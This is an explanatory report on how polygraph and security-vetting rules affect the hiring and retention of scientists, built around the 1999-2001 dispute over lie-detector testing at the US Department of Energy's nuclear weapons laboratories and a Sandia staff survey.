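# Effects of polygraph and vetting requirements on recruiting and retaining scientists

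## How screening works and how it could cost a laboratory its scientists

Vetting is any check on a person's trustworthiness that a government or employer requires before or during access to sensitive work. It ranges from a records search to a polygraph (lie detector) test. Governments vet people to keep spies out and to catch those already inside. The checks may also turn away people who would have done the work honestly and well. That loss could matter a great deal to an employer of specialist scientists, because they are scarce and slow to train.

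The question became a public dispute in the United States in 1999, when the Department of Energy planned to give lie-detector tests to staff at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, its three laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Members of Congress had complained of weak security there. Many scientists protested that the tests would drive away the people the laboratories most needed. The Department went ahead, and did not stop testing staff without a specific cause until 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, a briefing for Congress.

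### Investigation and clearance

A security clearance is a government decision, made after a background investigation, that a person is eligible to see classified information. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) explains that a clearance alone does not give its holder access to any of that information. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026), in *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit*, a guide from the research institute RAND, add that the holder also needs a sponsoring agency, a job that requires the information and a signed non-disclosure agreement. The Energy Department issues its own clearances, and most nuclear weapons design work requires the higher one, the Q clearance.

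The process usually starts with a conditional job offer. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire on matters such as foreign contacts, drug use and arrests, and investigators then check the answers against records and interviews. An official called an adjudicator weighs the results against 13 published guidelines, including those on foreign influence, finances, alcohol, psychological conditions and criminal conduct. This can take several months or longer. Anyone who is cleared then faces regular record checks for as long as the job lasts.

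Investigators at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, interview a candidate's friends, neighbours, supervisors and co-workers, and may contact the candidate's current employer, according to NSA's *Suitability Process*, a guide for job candidates. A scientist with a good job elsewhere may not want that employer to know about the application.

Walsh and colleagues write that most agencies do not include a polygraph in this process, though certain intelligence and law-enforcement agencies may require one for particular jobs. At the weapons laboratories, most of the people the new rule covered already had their jobs and clearances. They had already put up with a background investigation, so they were probably more tolerant of vetting than scientists in general. They objected to the addition of the polygraph.

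### What a polygraph measures and what examiners ask

A screening polygraph is a lie-detector test that an agency gives to applicants or employees when it is not investigating a particular incident. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by an arm of the US National Academies, describes how the Energy Department ran its version. The examiner first obtained the person's consent and went through the questions in advance. The examiner then attached tubes around the chest and abdomen to record breathing, plates on two fingers to record electrical activity in the skin, which changes with sweating, and a blood-pressure cuff on the upper arm. The person then answered several runs of yes-or-no questions, with each run lasting four to seven minutes.

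The relevant questions covered what the Department wanted to know, such as "Have you been involved in espionage against the United States?" The control questions were meant to produce a reaction for comparison. If the examiner saw marked bodily reactions to the relevant questions, the verdict was "significant response", and more tests, interviews or an investigation followed. The other verdicts were "no significant response" and, if there was too little data, "no opinion". A session without complications took about two and a half hours.

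The polygraph records arousal. The usual theory is that a liar fears detection and that this fear shows in pulse, breathing and sweat. But a truthful person may also fear the test itself or a wrong verdict, and the charts can look the same. This is one reason the National Research Council judged the test too inaccurate to rely on for screening staff. Screening questions are also vague by nature. Honest people who are asked whether they ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person may be unsure of the answer, particularly if they have spent a career talking to other scientists about related subjects.

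How intrusive the test is depends on its scope. ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive 2* (2020), from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, defines two types of screening polygraph. A counterintelligence-scope polygraph covers spying, sabotage, terrorism, leaks, unreported foreign contacts and deliberate damage to government systems. A full-scope polygraph, which the directive calls "expanded scope", also covers crime, drugs and lies on the security forms. The NSA gives applicants a full-scope test. It includes questions on serious crime and on illegal drugs in the last two years, and it lasts two to four hours on average, according to the NSA's *Your Polygraph Examination* (2025).

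The Energy Department's tests were counterintelligence-scope. Its current rules, set out in *Topics within the scope of a polygraph examination*, also forbid examiners to probe a person's thoughts or beliefs. The scope of a test matters for recruiting because many more scientists have smoked marijuana than have sold secrets. Evidence about one type of test may therefore not apply to the other.

### Four ways to lose people

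Some people look for work elsewhere when they read, or hear from a friend, that a job requires a polygraph. Because they never apply, nobody at the laboratory learns about them.

Other scientists apply but may drop out because they tire of waiting, take another offer, object to the questionnaire or refuse the polygraph. The agency may also reject them at any of several stages. Under the Energy Department's rules, anyone could decline a polygraph, but the Department could then refuse to hire that person for the post.

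Some existing staff move to work that needs no test, so the laboratory keeps them but the weapons programme loses their skills. The Energy Department was supposed to find posts of equal standing for those who refused the test, but in Sandia's *Polygraphs and Security* (1999), a panel of senior scientists and engineers warned that such posts might not exist in so specialised a field. Other staff resign. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from demanding polygraphs, so a scientist who left for an ordinary company would normally no longer face the test.

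If the people who leave are better than those who stay, the number of departures understates the damage. One reason to expect this is that people with the best outside offers give up the least by leaving. Another is the Sandia panel's argument that some staff would refuse the test on principle, because it had not been shown to work, and that losing them would eventually lower the calibre of the technical staff. People with graduate degrees in physics are harder to convince that a polygraph works, and a weapons laboratory wants that skepticism in its scientists. However, the panel's members worked at a laboratory facing the tests, and their argument was a forecast, made without measurements of who would leave.

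Polygraph screening may also keep away some people the laboratory should not hire. The National Research Council doubted the test's accuracy but thought screening might deter poor security risks from applying. A would-be spy who believes the polygraph works has good reason to avoid it, even if it doesn't work. The laboratory benefits when such a person doesn't apply, but in hiring figures that person looks the same as a lost recruit.

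Nobody has the numbers needed to tell how far this offsets the loss. Suppose 5,000 people are thinking of applying and five of them are spies. If the requirement deters all five spies and only one in fifty of the others, the laboratory loses about 100 honest candidates. That might be worthwhile, given the harm one spy with access to weapon designs can do. It is less likely to be worthwhile if spies train themselves to pass and apply anyway.

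### The arithmetic of false positives

A false positive is an innocent person whom the test marks as deceptive. The Sandia panel used a simple example to show why screening produces so many of them. The panel assumed that 1% of 5,000 employees with Q clearances, or 50 people, are spies. It also assumed that the test is right 90% of the time for spies and innocent people alike, a figure it called very generous for screening. The test would then catch 45 of the 50 spies, but it would also flag 10% of the 4,950 innocent people, or 495. Almost 92% of the 540 people under suspicion would be innocent.

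One spy in every hundred employees is an extraordinarily high rate to assume, and it makes the test look better than it would be in practice. With five spies among the 5,000, the same test flags about 504 people, more than 99% of them innocent. The number of false alarms barely changes because it depends on the number of innocent employees, which is nearly the same in both cases.

The Department told staff to expect about 2% positive results, well below one in ten. In a group of 5,000 employees, that would be 100 people. If the group included five spies and the test flagged all of them, the other 95 people flagged would still be innocent.

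| Assumptions for 5,000 people tested | People flagged | Innocent people among them | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 spies, 90% accuracy | 540 | 495 (92%) | 5 |
| 5 spies, 90% accuracy | about 504 | about 500 (over 99%) | 0 or 1 |
| 5 spies, 2% positive results | 100 | at least 95 | unknown, from 0 to 5 |

Examiners can lower the rate of positive results to 2% by requiring a stronger reaction before they call a result positive, but then more spies pass. The National Research Council illustrated this tradeoff with a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included 10 spies, assuming a test more accurate than the evidence supports. If the test were set to catch eight of the spies, it would also flag 1,598 loyal employees. If it were set to flag only 39 loyal employees, it would miss eight spies. A low positive rate therefore weakens both the security case for the test and the staff's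 reason to fear it.

The fear does not vanish, because the tests recur. The Department planned to retest people in many of these posts every five years, with extra tests at irregular intervals. A thirty-year career would bring six scheduled tests, counting the first. If an innocent person has a 2% chance of a positive result each time, the chance of at least one over the career is

1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 0.11, or about 11%.

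At the 10% error rate of the Sandia example it would be 47%.

Both figures assume that the errors are independent, so that a false positive on one test doesn't change the chance of another. That is doubtful, because some people are more anxious than others, and someone who has failed once will probably be more frightened at the next session. If the same 2% of staff failed every time, the career risk would be 2% across the workforce but close to certain for those people. If no one ever failed twice, it would be 12%, so 11% is near the top of the possible range.

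A loyal scientist with a clearance gains almost nothing by passing the test, but failing it brings suspicion that is hard to dispel, since nobody can prove that they have never given away a secret. The Sandia panel thought that failing could hurt people's careers even if investigators later cleared them. The National Research Council warned that a test with many false positives might force managers to "stall or sacrifice the careers" of a large number of loyal employees. Scientists can remove this risk at once by moving to a job that does not require the test.

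Whether scientists would leave over this risk depends partly on how much they think a false positive would harm their careers. If a scientist expects to lose two years of useful work, an 11% chance of a false positive amounts to an expected loss of less than three months over a whole career, and few people would resign over that. If a false positive would end the only career the scientist has trained for, the same 11% chance is a much stronger reason to leave. This calculation also omits the distress of being accused, which some people will mind more than any delay.

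### What each kind of evidence can show

Showing that scientists have a motive to leave does not establish that any of them left. Much of the evidence that they do is testimony, in which scientists, managers or recruiters report what they have seen or what they expect. Testimony can show that losses happen and how they come about, but it is a poor guide to how often. *Insights and Tools to Improve the Applicant Experience* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, concluded that vetting directly affects recruitment and retention and can put off qualified applicants. Besides earlier RAND studies and a review of websites, it drew on four interviews with government vetting specialists and three listening sessions with security officers from industry. This sample was small, as the study acknowledged, and it consisted of people who work in vetting, not applicants who gave up.

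Surveys can measure stated intention, which is what people say they would do if a requirement were introduced. They may overstate departures, because ticking a box marked "resign" commits no one to leaving, while actually resigning may mean losing a salary and a pension and moving to another city. Staff who hope to stop a rule also have a motive to exaggerate. Surveys can also understate departures, since someone who expected to tolerate the test may leave after a bad session. Stated intention can be checked against observed behaviour, which is what people did once the requirement was in force.

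Personnel records capture some of that behaviour. The usual measure is attrition, the share of a workforce that leaves in a year. But the records don't include people who never applied, and attrition doesn't count people who moved to untested work in the same laboratory. Attrition is also hard to interpret because of confounders, other events at the same time that could have caused the same losses. Suppose a laboratory of 5,000 normally loses 200 people a year, or 4%, and the polygraph drives out 50 more. Attrition rises to 5%, but a good year for hiring in private industry could cause the same increase.

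If tested staff leave more often than similar untested staff over the same years, a booming job market is a less likely explanation, since it affected both groups. But the two groups may differ in age, pay and outside job prospects, because the Energy Department tested people in its most sensitive posts.

Experiments avoid this difficulty by randomly assigning who sees the requirement. A researcher shows a random half of a group a job description that mentions a polygraph and shows the other half the same description without it. Any difference in willingness to apply, beyond what chance would produce, is due to the requirement. Experiments can also include people who would never have applied and so don't appear in any laboratory's files. But the job is usually imaginary, and unless participants are making real applications, the experiment measures only what they say they would do.

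## The weapons scientists' protests, 1999 to 2001

### From a spy scare to a testing rule

In 1998 US intelligence found evidence that China might have stolen nuclear weapons secrets from the Energy Department's laboratories. Suspicion fell on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born US citizen who worked at Los Alamos. Prosecutors indicted him on 59 counts of breaching the rules on classified nuclear information, and he pleaded guilty to one, according to the Congressional Research Service. They never charged him with spying. President Clinton had already ordered the Department in February 1998 to strengthen its defences against spies and to consider polygraph screening.

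Lee's 1998 polygraph later became an argument against the method. Three examiners who reviewed the test found no sign of deception, while a fourth, from the FBI, concluded from the same results that he was lying. The Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group in New Mexico, describes the case in its guide *Polygraphs and You*.

The Department of Energy began by issuing an internal notice on 17 March 1999 that required a counterintelligence-scope polygraph for certain sensitive posts. The notice covered only federal employees (Department of Energy, 2006). It did not apply to the weapons scientists, who worked for contractors such as the University of California, which ran Los Alamos and Livermore.

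Five months later, on 18 August, the Department of Energy's draft *Polygraph Examination Regulation* (1999) extended the tests to contractor staff, including scientists, and to job applicants. Most of its eight categories of post were particular offices or programmes, but one covered anyone with access to designated information on the design and operation of nuclear weapons. William O'Connell, president of an independent employees' organisation at Livermore, warned that this could include everyone who used a Q clearance for classified work. The Department later denied intending this, but in September staff had only the draft, which did not identify the posts that officials would pick. Many people who were unlikely to be picked therefore had reason to protest.

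### The hearings

The Department of Energy held four public hearings between 14 and 22 September, one at each weapons laboratory and one in Washington. At these hearings 87 people spoke, and the Department received another 105 written comments. The transcript of the Livermore hearing on the Department's *Polygraph Examination Regulation* (1999) shows that 20 people, most of them long-serving staff, spoke in the morning session and that none of them backed the plan.

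Officials spoke first, among them Gordon Barland of the Defense Department's polygraph school, who cited three studies in which 208 volunteers played spies or innocent employees. When examiners reached a verdict, they correctly judged 93% of the "guilty" and 94% of the innocent. He also gave early results from an unpublished study of real examinations, in which the figures were 72% and 87%. The 87% figure means that examiners wrongly judged about one truthful person in eight to be lying, several times the 2% of positive results that the Department had told staff to expect.

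Jeffrey Colvin, a physicist, recruited young researchers with doctorates for a Livermore programme. He said that few people had the right training and that the laboratory already struggled to win them from universities. If he had to tell candidates about a polygraph, he said, his "already difficult recruiting job becomes impossible". He also reported that Livermore scientists were presenting 33% fewer papers at the American Physical Society's November meeting than the year before, but conceded that the drop could have several causes. The proposed rule was less than a month old, so the wider row over security is a more likely cause than the polygraph.

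Douglas Post opposed the plan, although he had taken a polygraph himself for a National Security Agency clearance and thought that some of his colleagues' fears were perhaps unfounded. Post led about 100 physicists, computer scientists and engineers who wrote simulations of nuclear weapons. He told the panel that his opinion of the test and theirs were irrelevant to recruiting, because his staff were scared of it and could easily work elsewhere. Silicon Valley was 45 miles away, and he already had to offer lower pay than industry, no stock options and a clearance process that could take more than a year.

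Four of Post's best people had left in the previous two months over security issues. One had waited 13 months for a clearance and took a job at the software company Netscape a week before it came through. Another disliked the security atmosphere, including the two times the Department had ordered work to stop. Post did not say that either man left because of the polygraph. His better evidence concerned two candidates with job offers who had told him they were worried about the test, but neither had decided when he spoke. Post was a credible witness because he had little personal fear of the polygraph, although as a manager with vacancies to fill, he had his own reason to resist anything that made hiring harder.

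Another speaker, computer scientist John Hobson, said he would refuse the test even if that ended his 27-year career at the laboratory. Richard Sharp was just as angry but expected to take it "under duress" because he could not afford to quit. He said that if he were three or four years older, he would throw down his badge and walk out.

Sharp's position fits an argument that Tom Reitter, a mechanical engineer, had made earlier that morning. Reitter thought that staff between 40 and 60 would put up with the tests, because they wanted the university's pension and because technical employers elsewhere were biased against people over 40. He thought the best and the youngest staff would leave because they had the most options, though the damage might not show immediately. If he was right, the veterans who filled the hearing were the least likely to leave, and resignations in the first year or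 two would be a poor measure of the harm.

William Tong, who was Chinese-American, was on a year-to-year contract at Livermore and hoped for a permanent job. He feared that after the Lee case, the public would assume a suspect was guilty if word leaked out that he had refused the test. Joel Wong, who had worked there for 14 years, worried that examiners' unconscious cultural biases would lead them to misread Asian Americans. The polygraph requirement probably seemed riskier to some scientists than to others.

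Mark Mallah, a former FBI agent who had failed such a test, also addressed the audience. He said that a routine counterintelligence polygraph in 1995 led to a false accusation of unauthorised contact with a foreign intelligence service. The FBI put him under 24-hour surveillance, searched his home and questioned his family and friends. It took him nearly two years to clear his name.

George Chapline, a theoretical physicist, told the one story of someone who had accepted testing and stayed. A friend of his, who had left Livermore for a Navy weapons centre at China Lake, found the polygraph "very scary" but regarded it as a necessary part of working there.

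Hearings like these cannot show how many staff objected or how many would leave. People without strong feelings about the polygraph had little reason to speak, so the speakers were predictably almost unanimous. Nobody at Livermore that morning estimated how many scientists the tests would drive out, but Reitter asked the Department for detailed research on the question before it dismissed the risk.

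### The petition and the letter from Congress

More than 300 nuclear weapons designers at Los Alamos signed a petition against the tests, according to Saldarini's *DOE lie-detector tests for employees criticized*, a news report from the eve of the Washington hearing. The petition is better evidence of broad opposition than the hearings, since it covers more people, all from the group that was hardest for the laboratories to replace. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and the signatories objected that polygraphs are unreliable but did not threaten to leave.

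Critics outside the laboratories linked the polygraph to staffing. Steven Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, argued at the Washington hearing that employees were the laboratories' most valuable asset. If the polygraph drove them away, he said, the Department would have weakened the country's weapons technology in a way that no foreign spy ever had.

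Ellen Tauscher, a member of Congress whose district included Livermore, wrote to Energy Secretary Bill Richardson on 28 September. She asked him to drop the expanded programme and suspend all polygraph tests until the Department had worked out an alternative. She calculated that even a test that was right 95% of the time would put 50 careers at risk for every thousand scientists tested. She also warned that the plan could harm recruitment and retention. Inside the Pentagon's *Lawmaker Wants DOE to Abandon Expanded Polygraph Testing at Labs* (1999) reprinted the letter.

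Tauscher reported that many of the scientists at the Livermore hearing had said they would rather retire early than face random testing. None of the morning's speakers said exactly that. Sharp came closest, but he was too young to retire early. Others may have said it when the hearing resumed in the afternoon. Even if they did, a threat to retire early is easier to make than a threat to resign, because people near retirement give up less by leaving.

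### The Sandia scientists' argument about talent

The panel of senior scientists and engineers at Sandia finished its report on 21 October. Paul Robinson, the laboratory's head, had asked for advice because he did not know what position its managers should take. The panel described how the tests could cause the laboratory to lose staff.

The panel warned about failed tests, refusals on principle and the shortage of equivalent jobs. It also said that a transfer to less sensitive work could interrupt a career and remain on record. An executive order kept a federal employee's refusal out of their personnel file, but it was unclear whether laboratory staff had the same protection.

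The panel also expected the tests to lower the commitment of the people who stayed, because they would see that their employer distrusted them and relied on a method without scientific support. New recruits would have to hear about the polygraph before they accepted a job, and the panel asked the Department how it meant to limit the damage. The panel cited a recent survey of Sandia employees as evidence of staff opinion.

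How much of this would happen depended mainly on how many people failed or refused the test, and the panel had no good figures for either. It suggested that examiners might label between 10% and 50% of those tested as security risks. That range came from published accuracy rates for screening, and it assumed that the Department wouldn't try to limit the number of positive results, though the panel expected it to. The argument about refusal is stronger, because a scientist who objects to the method will object even if everyone passes.

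### Congress steps in and Richardson cuts the numbers

While the Department collected comments, Congress wrote its own requirement into the annual defence bill. O'Connell and Tauscher both thought the bill was narrower than the Department's plan, and Tauscher recommended it as a model. The bill became law on 5 October 1999, the day after the comment period closed.

The new law required a polygraph for everyone in the special access programmes, which are secret projects with tighter controls than ordinary classified work. It also required one for everyone in a programme for people with access to large quantities of nuclear material usable in weapons, including guards and truck drivers. Congress told the Department to plan for testing people who handled nuclear explosives and people with access to the most sensitive intelligence reports.

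The law was much broader than its supporters had supposed. The Department had meant to test only people in particular posts within its eight categories, but Congress required a test for everyone in the programmes it named.

The Department of Energy set aside the scientists' main objection, that polygraphs don't work, in the final version of its *Polygraph Examination Regulation* (1999), published on 17 December. The Department reasoned that it was no longer free to act on that objection because Congress had now made a polygraph programme mandatory.

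The scientists had more success in limiting the number of people tested. On 13 December Richardson announced that he would test only about 800 people. He said he had taken the scientists' comments seriously, and cited an October study by the National Academy of Sciences, which had urged him to weigh the "chilling effect" of wider testing against any gain in security. The Department of Energy's announcement, *DOE Polygraph Implementation Plan Announced* (1999), added that he would ask Congress to narrow the law to match.

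Protest therefore changed policy within four months, at least on paper, but the cut did little for the most specialised scientists. *Counterintelligence Polygraph Implementation Plan*, a memorandum by Richardson (1999), lists the posts still subject to polygraphs. They included weapons scientists and engineers who handled nuclear explosives, and people with full technical knowledge of the most secret projects or of several secret projects. Many of the people the laboratories might lose and could not replace were still on the list.

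The scientists won some smaller concessions too. The Department raised the minimum notice of a test from 48 hours to ten working days, added a medical exemption, and promised not to add questions about private life without another round of public comment. It also stopped calling the tests "voluntary", a word that had annoyed many commenters.

### What the final rule meant for people who refused

A job applicant who refused a polygraph test that Congress required could not be hired for the post. If only the Department's own rule required the test, officials could choose whether to hire the applicant. Existing staff who refused lost access to the work that required the test but kept their security clearance. The Department promised to make every reasonable effort to find its own employees another job within commuting distance and to keep the refusal out of their files. It only encouraged contractors,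 who employed the weapons scientists, to make a similar effort.

The Department admitted that if a person's skills were tied to one of the tested programmes, it "may have no reasonable option other than to terminate" their employment. The Sandia panel had raised the same problem two months earlier. A weapons designer who refused the test could therefore keep a clearance but have no work that required it.

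The Department accepted that new security measures "may be factors" in whether it could attract and keep the best scientists. But it replied that the laboratories' staffing troubles were older than the polygraph proposal, and that a government commission had described them in March 1999 as part of a war for talent with private industry. This was correct, and it is a reason not to blame the polygraph for every later resignation.

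The Department also argued that the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency and the agency that runs American spy satellites all used polygraphs and still hired and kept top scientists, but it gave no figures. Scientists at those agencies knew about the polygraph when they applied, so anyone who could not bear it had already gone elsewhere. The laboratories were imposing it on people who had taken their jobs without it. The comparison suggests that a laboratory can eventually staff itself with people who accept testing, but it does not show how many existing staff would leave first or whether their replacements would be as good.

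### The law of 2000

Richardson did not get the narrower law he wanted. In the summer of 2000, two hard drives containing nuclear weapons data went missing at Los Alamos and then turned up, and Congress was furious. The House of Representatives voted to withhold the pay of any Los Alamos employee who failed to take a required polygraph. Hoffman (2000) reported in *Polygraph Bill Raises Concerns* that a House committee had approved a separate bill to test everyone with access to a vault that held nuclear weapons data.

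Hoffman also wrote that several scientists had given up weapons work at Los Alamos the year before, and that talk of leaving had increased. He gave no names or exact number, and the polygraph proposal was only one of the difficulties the scientists had faced that year. William Sullivan, an engineer at Sandia, told Hoffman that classified work was a choice and that people would stop choosing it if Congress made it threatening enough.

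In October Congress passed a second law, which required a polygraph for everyone at the Department with access to "sensitive compartmented information", or closely held intelligence reports. It had earlier asked only for a plan for testing these employees. Energy officials had pleaded against the requirement. Clinton signed the bill but complained that it was unrealistic and would damage national security. Edward Curran, the former FBI official who headed the Department's counterintelligence, told Widener (2000), in *New polygraph law may mean tests for thousands of lab employees*, that the requirement was "a punishment to DOE". By now he was arguing, like the scientists, that the Department should test fewer people.

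### How many people the tests covered

Published counts range from 800 to 20,000, mainly because some include everyone a law or rule made eligible for testing and others include only the people officials planned to test. Pincus (2000), in *Energy Dept. Polygraph Program Expanded*, a newspaper report on the second law, gives a somewhat higher count for the first law than the Department did.

| Date | Count | Who gave it | What it covers |
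|---|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | about 800 | Congressional Research Service | People in the first testing programme |
| August 1999 | under 3,000 | Curran, in Widener | People the Department meant to test under the draft rule |
| October 1999 | over 13,000 | Department of Energy | Everyone in the four groups named by Congress |
| October 1999 | 15,000 | Pincus | Everyone covered by the first law |
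| December 1999 | about 800 | Department of Energy | People Richardson planned to test |
| October 2000 | near 20,000 | Pincus | Everyone covered by both laws |

The Congressional Research Service's figure of 800 people for March 1999 is probably a mistake. It describes them as federal and contractor employees, but the March notice did not apply to contractors. The Service's source is the Department's announcement from December, when the new plan covered 800 people.

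Richardson's reduction to 800 people may also have been smaller than it appeared. Pincus reported that Richardson hoped to test 800 people immediately and another 2,200 later. That total of 3,000 was roughly the number the Department had in mind before the protests. If so, the scientists had only delayed testing for most of the people on the list.

The total of 20,000 is also doubtful. Pincus wrote that the second law added 5,000 people, and Widener put the number between 6,000 and 7,000. But the Department's earlier count of 13,000 already included people with access to the intelligence reports. Either the Department had missed many of them, or the later totals include some people twice.

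Far fewer people had taken a test, just under 1,500 by November 2000, and Curran said that none had failed. The Department had predicted a 2% rate of positive results, which would have meant about 30. Curran may have been counting only final outcomes, after further interviews had cleared people whose first test looked bad. Either way, the tests had not ruined careers on the scale that many scientists had feared.

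The Department had about a dozen examiners, who could give around 1,000 tests a year between them. Testing 20,000 people every five years would require 4,000 tests a year. The first law also required new guards and drivers to pass a polygraph before they started work, and a senior official told Pincus that this had delayed the testing of scientists. At the end of 2000, more than nine in ten of the people covered had not been tested. Anyone who had left over the polygraph by then was probably reacting to the prospect of a test rather than to having taken one.

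## The September 1999 survey of Sandia's technical staff

At the Sandia hearing on 16 September, two days after the Livermore hearing, Rob Easterling, a senior scientist at Sandia, gave officials an estimate of how many people a laboratory might lose because of the polygraph. He presented the results of a survey of Sandia's technical staff that he had conducted with his colleague Dianna Blair. The hearing transcript, the Department of Energy's *Public Hearing Polygraph Examination Regulation* (1999), includes the results.

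### How the survey worked

Easterling and Blair sent a short questionnaire to 600 members of the technical staff and gave them about a week to reply. They used a stratified random sample, dividing the staff into new, mid-career and long-serving employees and picking people at random within each group. They told staff that this was a scientific exercise, "not just a telephone call-in show". Although the week included Labor Day, 450 people (75%) replied.

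Because Easterling and Blair chose whom to ask, they also reached staff who would never have spoken at a hearing.

Four of the questions concerned hiring and retention:

- Would you have applied to Sandia as a new hire if employment required a polygraph?
- Would a polygraph requirement stop you from applying for another position within Sandia?
- If your own position required a polygraph, would you try to transfer out?
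- Would you quit Sandia to avoid taking one?

People could answer "maybe" to each, because Easterling thought circumstances could change how they felt. The survey also asked what the tests would do to morale and security.

About 150 respondents, one in three, added comments, which Easterling gave to the Department with a written report. The Sandia panel later quoted passages from the report but none of the comments. Neither those passages nor Easterling's testimony includes each group's size or results.

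### What the staff said

| Response to a polygraph requirement | Would | Might |
|---|---|---|
| Not have applied to Sandia | 27% | 30% or slightly more |
| Not apply for another post at Sandia | 15% | 28% |
| Transfer out of a post that required the test | 9% | 23% |
| Resign from Sandia | 2% | 13% |

The hearing transcript garbles the answer on transferring out, making it appear that 9% said they would not transfer. For this answer, the table uses the written report's figures, as the Sandia panel quoted them.

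More than half of the respondents said they would not, or might not, have applied for their jobs if a polygraph had been required. Only 2 percent of technical staff said they would resign to avoid one, and another 13 percent said they might.

The estimate of 20 resignations is based on all 1,000 people facing the test. If the Department tested one in ten, the same answers would imply two resignations. The rule's reach was still unclear in October, when Sandia's director, Paul Robinson, told staff that it could conceivably cover everyone with a Q clearance, according to *Turbulent times in Washington make for an interesting year at Sandia* in Sandia Lab News.

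Long-serving employees were more likely than new ones to say they would not have applied. Easterling suggested that the job market might have changed over 20 years, but the technology industry was competing hard for scientists in 1999, so new staff had alternatives too. Perhaps people who have had a long career find it easier to imagine a different one. Sandia's future recruits probably resembled its new staff more than its veterans, so the 27% may be too high a forecast for hiring.

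About 84% expected polygraph tests to harm morale. Roughly half of all respondents expected a somewhat negative effect and another third a very negative one, while only 3% expected an improvement. Respondents were much more divided on security, with about half expecting no effect, 30% a gain and 20% a loss. If everyone answered both questions, at least 14% must have expected both better security and worse morale, because 84% and 30% add up to 114%.

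Blair told the hearing that almost 70% of respondents expected polygraph tests to have no effect on security or to harm it. Easterling, using the same data, pointed out that more respondents expected the tests to improve security than to harm it. Both statements are correct, but Easterling's was less helpful to the campaign against the tests.

### Why so few said they would resign

Easterling explained that the consequences of saying no grew from one question to the next. He added that people find it easier to think about staying where they are than about moving.

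Scientists who dislike the polygraph will avoid it only if their dislike outweighs what they would lose by avoiding it. Fewer will therefore act as the potential loss grows. A person who says "I would not have applied" gives up nothing, because the decision is years in the past. Turning down another post means losing an opportunity but keeping a familiar job. Transferring out means abandoning a project and perhaps a specialism, and resigning means the greatest loss.

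Objectors were also less sure about resigning than about turning down an internal post. About a third of those who would or might turn down a post were definite about it, compared with about one in seven of those who would or might resign.

The pattern may reflect real differences in what people would do depending on how much they had to give up. Or people may have exaggerated most where it was easiest, since nobody can check whether a physicist hired in 1980 would have applied under a different rule. The survey data are not enough to separate these explanations, but under either one the 27% is a weaker guide to behaviour than the answers about leaving.

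The 2% may also depend on whether staff could move to another post within Sandia. Some of the 9% who said they would transfer presumably expected to find one. If there were no equivalent posts, as the Sandia panel feared, these people would have to choose between taking the test and resigning, and some might resign. A laboratory that wants to limit resignations therefore has good reason to make transfers easy, although its weapons programme loses the person either way.

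### Sampling error and missing replies

Even a well-drawn sample of 450 people will differ somewhat from the whole staff by chance. For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error on the 27% is

1.96 × √(0.27 × 0.73 / 450) ≈ 0.041, or about 4 percentage points.

On that basis, the figure for the whole technical staff is probably between 23% and 31%. The sample was stratified, so the margin could be somewhat wider or narrower.

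The 2% who would resign amount to about nine people, if Easterling counted every reply equally. He may have weighted the replies instead, since his written report described the 27% as an estimate for the whole technical staff. Five more people would have raised the share who would resign to 3%, and sampling error alone gives that share a range of roughly 1% to 4%.

The 150 people who did not reply create more uncertainty. About 122 of the 450 respondents said they would not have applied. The share among all 600 would be 20% if none of the missing 150 agreed with them and 45% if all 150 did.

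| Answer | Reported | Range from sampling error | Range if none or all of the missing 150 agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would not have applied | 27% | 23–31% | 20–45% |
| Would not apply for another post | 15% | 12–18% | 11–36% |
| Would transfer out | 9% | 6–12% | 7–32% |
| Would resign | 2% | 1–4% | 1.5–26.5% |

The upper limits in the last column are very unlikely. To reach 26.5%, every nonrespondent would have to be ready to resign over the polygraph, and people that angry had a strong reason to reply. Many nonrespondents were probably on holiday or busy. The 27% who said they would not have applied would fall to 24% if nonrespondents were half as likely as respondents to say so, and rise to 34% if they were twice as likely. Missing replies are therefore unlikely to change the recruiting result very much.

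### What losing 27% would mean for hiring

If 27% of potential applicants stay away, a laboratory that used to attract 1,000 applicants attracts 730. To get back to 1,000, it has to reach about 1.37 times as many people (1 ÷ 0.73). If half of those who answered "maybe" also stayed away, it would have to reach about 1.7 times as many.

Easterling also asked how much further down its list of applicants Sandia would have to go. If the laboratory would otherwise hire the best 100 of 1,000 applicants, and the requirement removes 27% of applicants regardless of ability, it loses 27 of its first 100 choices and replaces them with people ranked roughly 101st to 137th. Those people may be almost as good in a large field, but in a speciality with only a few dozen qualified candidates nationwide, the laboratory may find no replacements.

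The respondents already worked at Sandia, which had judged them all good enough for the job, so their answers are more relevant to this calculation than a poll of scientists in general would be. But they had also chosen weapons work and accepted its background checks, so scientists outside the laboratory might object to a polygraph more strongly.

### Reasons to doubt the answers

Easterling warned that people might act differently when they faced a real requirement, so the results could not predict exactly how many applicants would turn Sandia down. He thought much would depend on how fair and effective the programme seemed once it began.

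Staff had little information about the polygraph tests. David Baldwin, who worked on weapon controls at Sandia, told the hearing that he could not find out whether the tests would be routine or apply only to a selected sample. Respondents therefore had to imagine the test they were being asked about, and someone who pictured a hostile interrogation every year would answer differently from someone who pictured a calm session every five years.

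The timing probably encouraged them to imagine the worst. Officials gave technical briefings at the laboratories the same week, and the Los Alamos staff bulletin described the one there as "sometimes contentious" (Daily Newsbulletin's *Questions about reliability of polygraph tests and clearances dominate Tuesday meeting* (1999)). Blair attended a briefing on 7 September and said it had eroded what little confidence she had in the polygraph.

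Sandia's staff had other grievances. Frazier and Murphy, who interviewed the laboratory's leaders for its newspaper, described the year as one of the roughest in a long time and listed the spy allegations, a halt to work over security and a serious budget shortfall alongside the polygraph. People who were already unhappy may have been readier to say they would leave, so the same questions might have produced lower figures in a calmer year.

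Blair and Easterling, who wrote the survey, both campaigned against the policy. Blair told the hearing that the polygraph was like a faulty metal detector that sounds its alarm at random. Easterling spoke for himself, but as part of a joint presentation by senior scientists who opposed the tests. He also sat on the Sandia panel, which credited Blair with "major contributions" to its report. The survey is therefore not independent support for the panel's argument, although the panel cited it as evidence.

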